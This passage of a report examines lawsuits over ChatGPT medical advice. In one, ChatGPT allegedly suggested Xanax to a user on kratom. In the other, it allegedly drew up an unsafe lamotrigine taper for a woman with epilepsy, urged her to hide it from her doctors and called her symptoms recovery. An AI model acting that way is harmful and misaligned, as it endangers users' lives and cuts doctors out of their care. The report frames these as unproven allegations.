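Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that when the case became public, OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Newer assistants seem less likely to make this mistake. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None of them repeated the error, though he found their answers incomplete. The test was informal, so it does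 not show much about how often such errors still occur.

### Lawsuits over stated doses

Two lawsuits against OpenAI, each over a death, involve doses. Court filings can contain long extracts from conversations, but they present one side's case, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was responsible for either death.

The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Nelson died on 31 May 2025. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from the parents' lawyers, Tech Justice Law, attributes his death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax (a sedative) and kratom (a herbal drug with opioid-like effects).

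According to the complaint, Nelson told ChatGPT he felt nauseous after taking kratom, and ChatGPT suggested 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax as one of his "best moves right now". Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the lawsuit alleges the suggestion was unprompted, but Gizmodo reports that Nelson had asked whether Xanax could reduce the nausea. The difference matters for assessing reliance because someone who proposes a drug may already be inclined to take it.

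For anxiety, 0.25 to 0.5 mg is an ordinary starting dose of Xanax, so someone checking only the number would probably have approved it. The danger came from combining it with other drugs. According to Android Authority, ChatGPT warned Nelson in the same session not to add alcohol to the mix, though the lawsuit says it did not mention the risk of death. Such a warning may also come too late if the assistant doesn't ask whether the user has already been drinking.

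The lawyers say ChatGPT's answers had the authority of someone Nelson thought he could trust. When his mother questioned whether the chatbot was always reliable, he told her it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to the complaint as recounted in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). If that account is accurate, he might have followed the advice however it was worded. Android Authority reports that OpenAI called the death heartbreaking but does not accept that ChatGPT was responsible.

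The second lawsuit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon software engineer with severe epilepsy, who died in Seattle in February 2026. Her parents sued in California on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

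The New York Times obtained one user's complete conversations with ChatGPT, more than 270,000 messages over three years. 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's investigation, reports that ChatGPT drew up a plan to reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero within weeks. After she had stopped, she asked whether she should resume the drug and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. Her parents also allege that it encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors and described abnormal symptoms as signs of recovery.

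Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes. Wan had sometimes had several seizures a day before she stopped, and people with uncontrolled epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so the timing alone does not establish the cause. OpenAI said it had retired the model involved and that newer models were better, 凤凰网 reports.

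An automatic check of the arithmetic in such a schedule could miss the main danger, which is that the plan would take someone with severe epilepsy off her medicine. Each daily dose might still follow correctly from the one before. A useful check would have to cover whether she should stop the drug at all and whether her doctor had agreed.

Wan's messages are better evidence about wording than anything in the bromide case, because they show what ChatGPT wrote before and after she changed her dose. They can't show what she would have done if ChatGPT had expressed doubt. She had come to see it as a friend, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. After so many earlier conversations, hedging one answer about lamotrigine might have had little effect.
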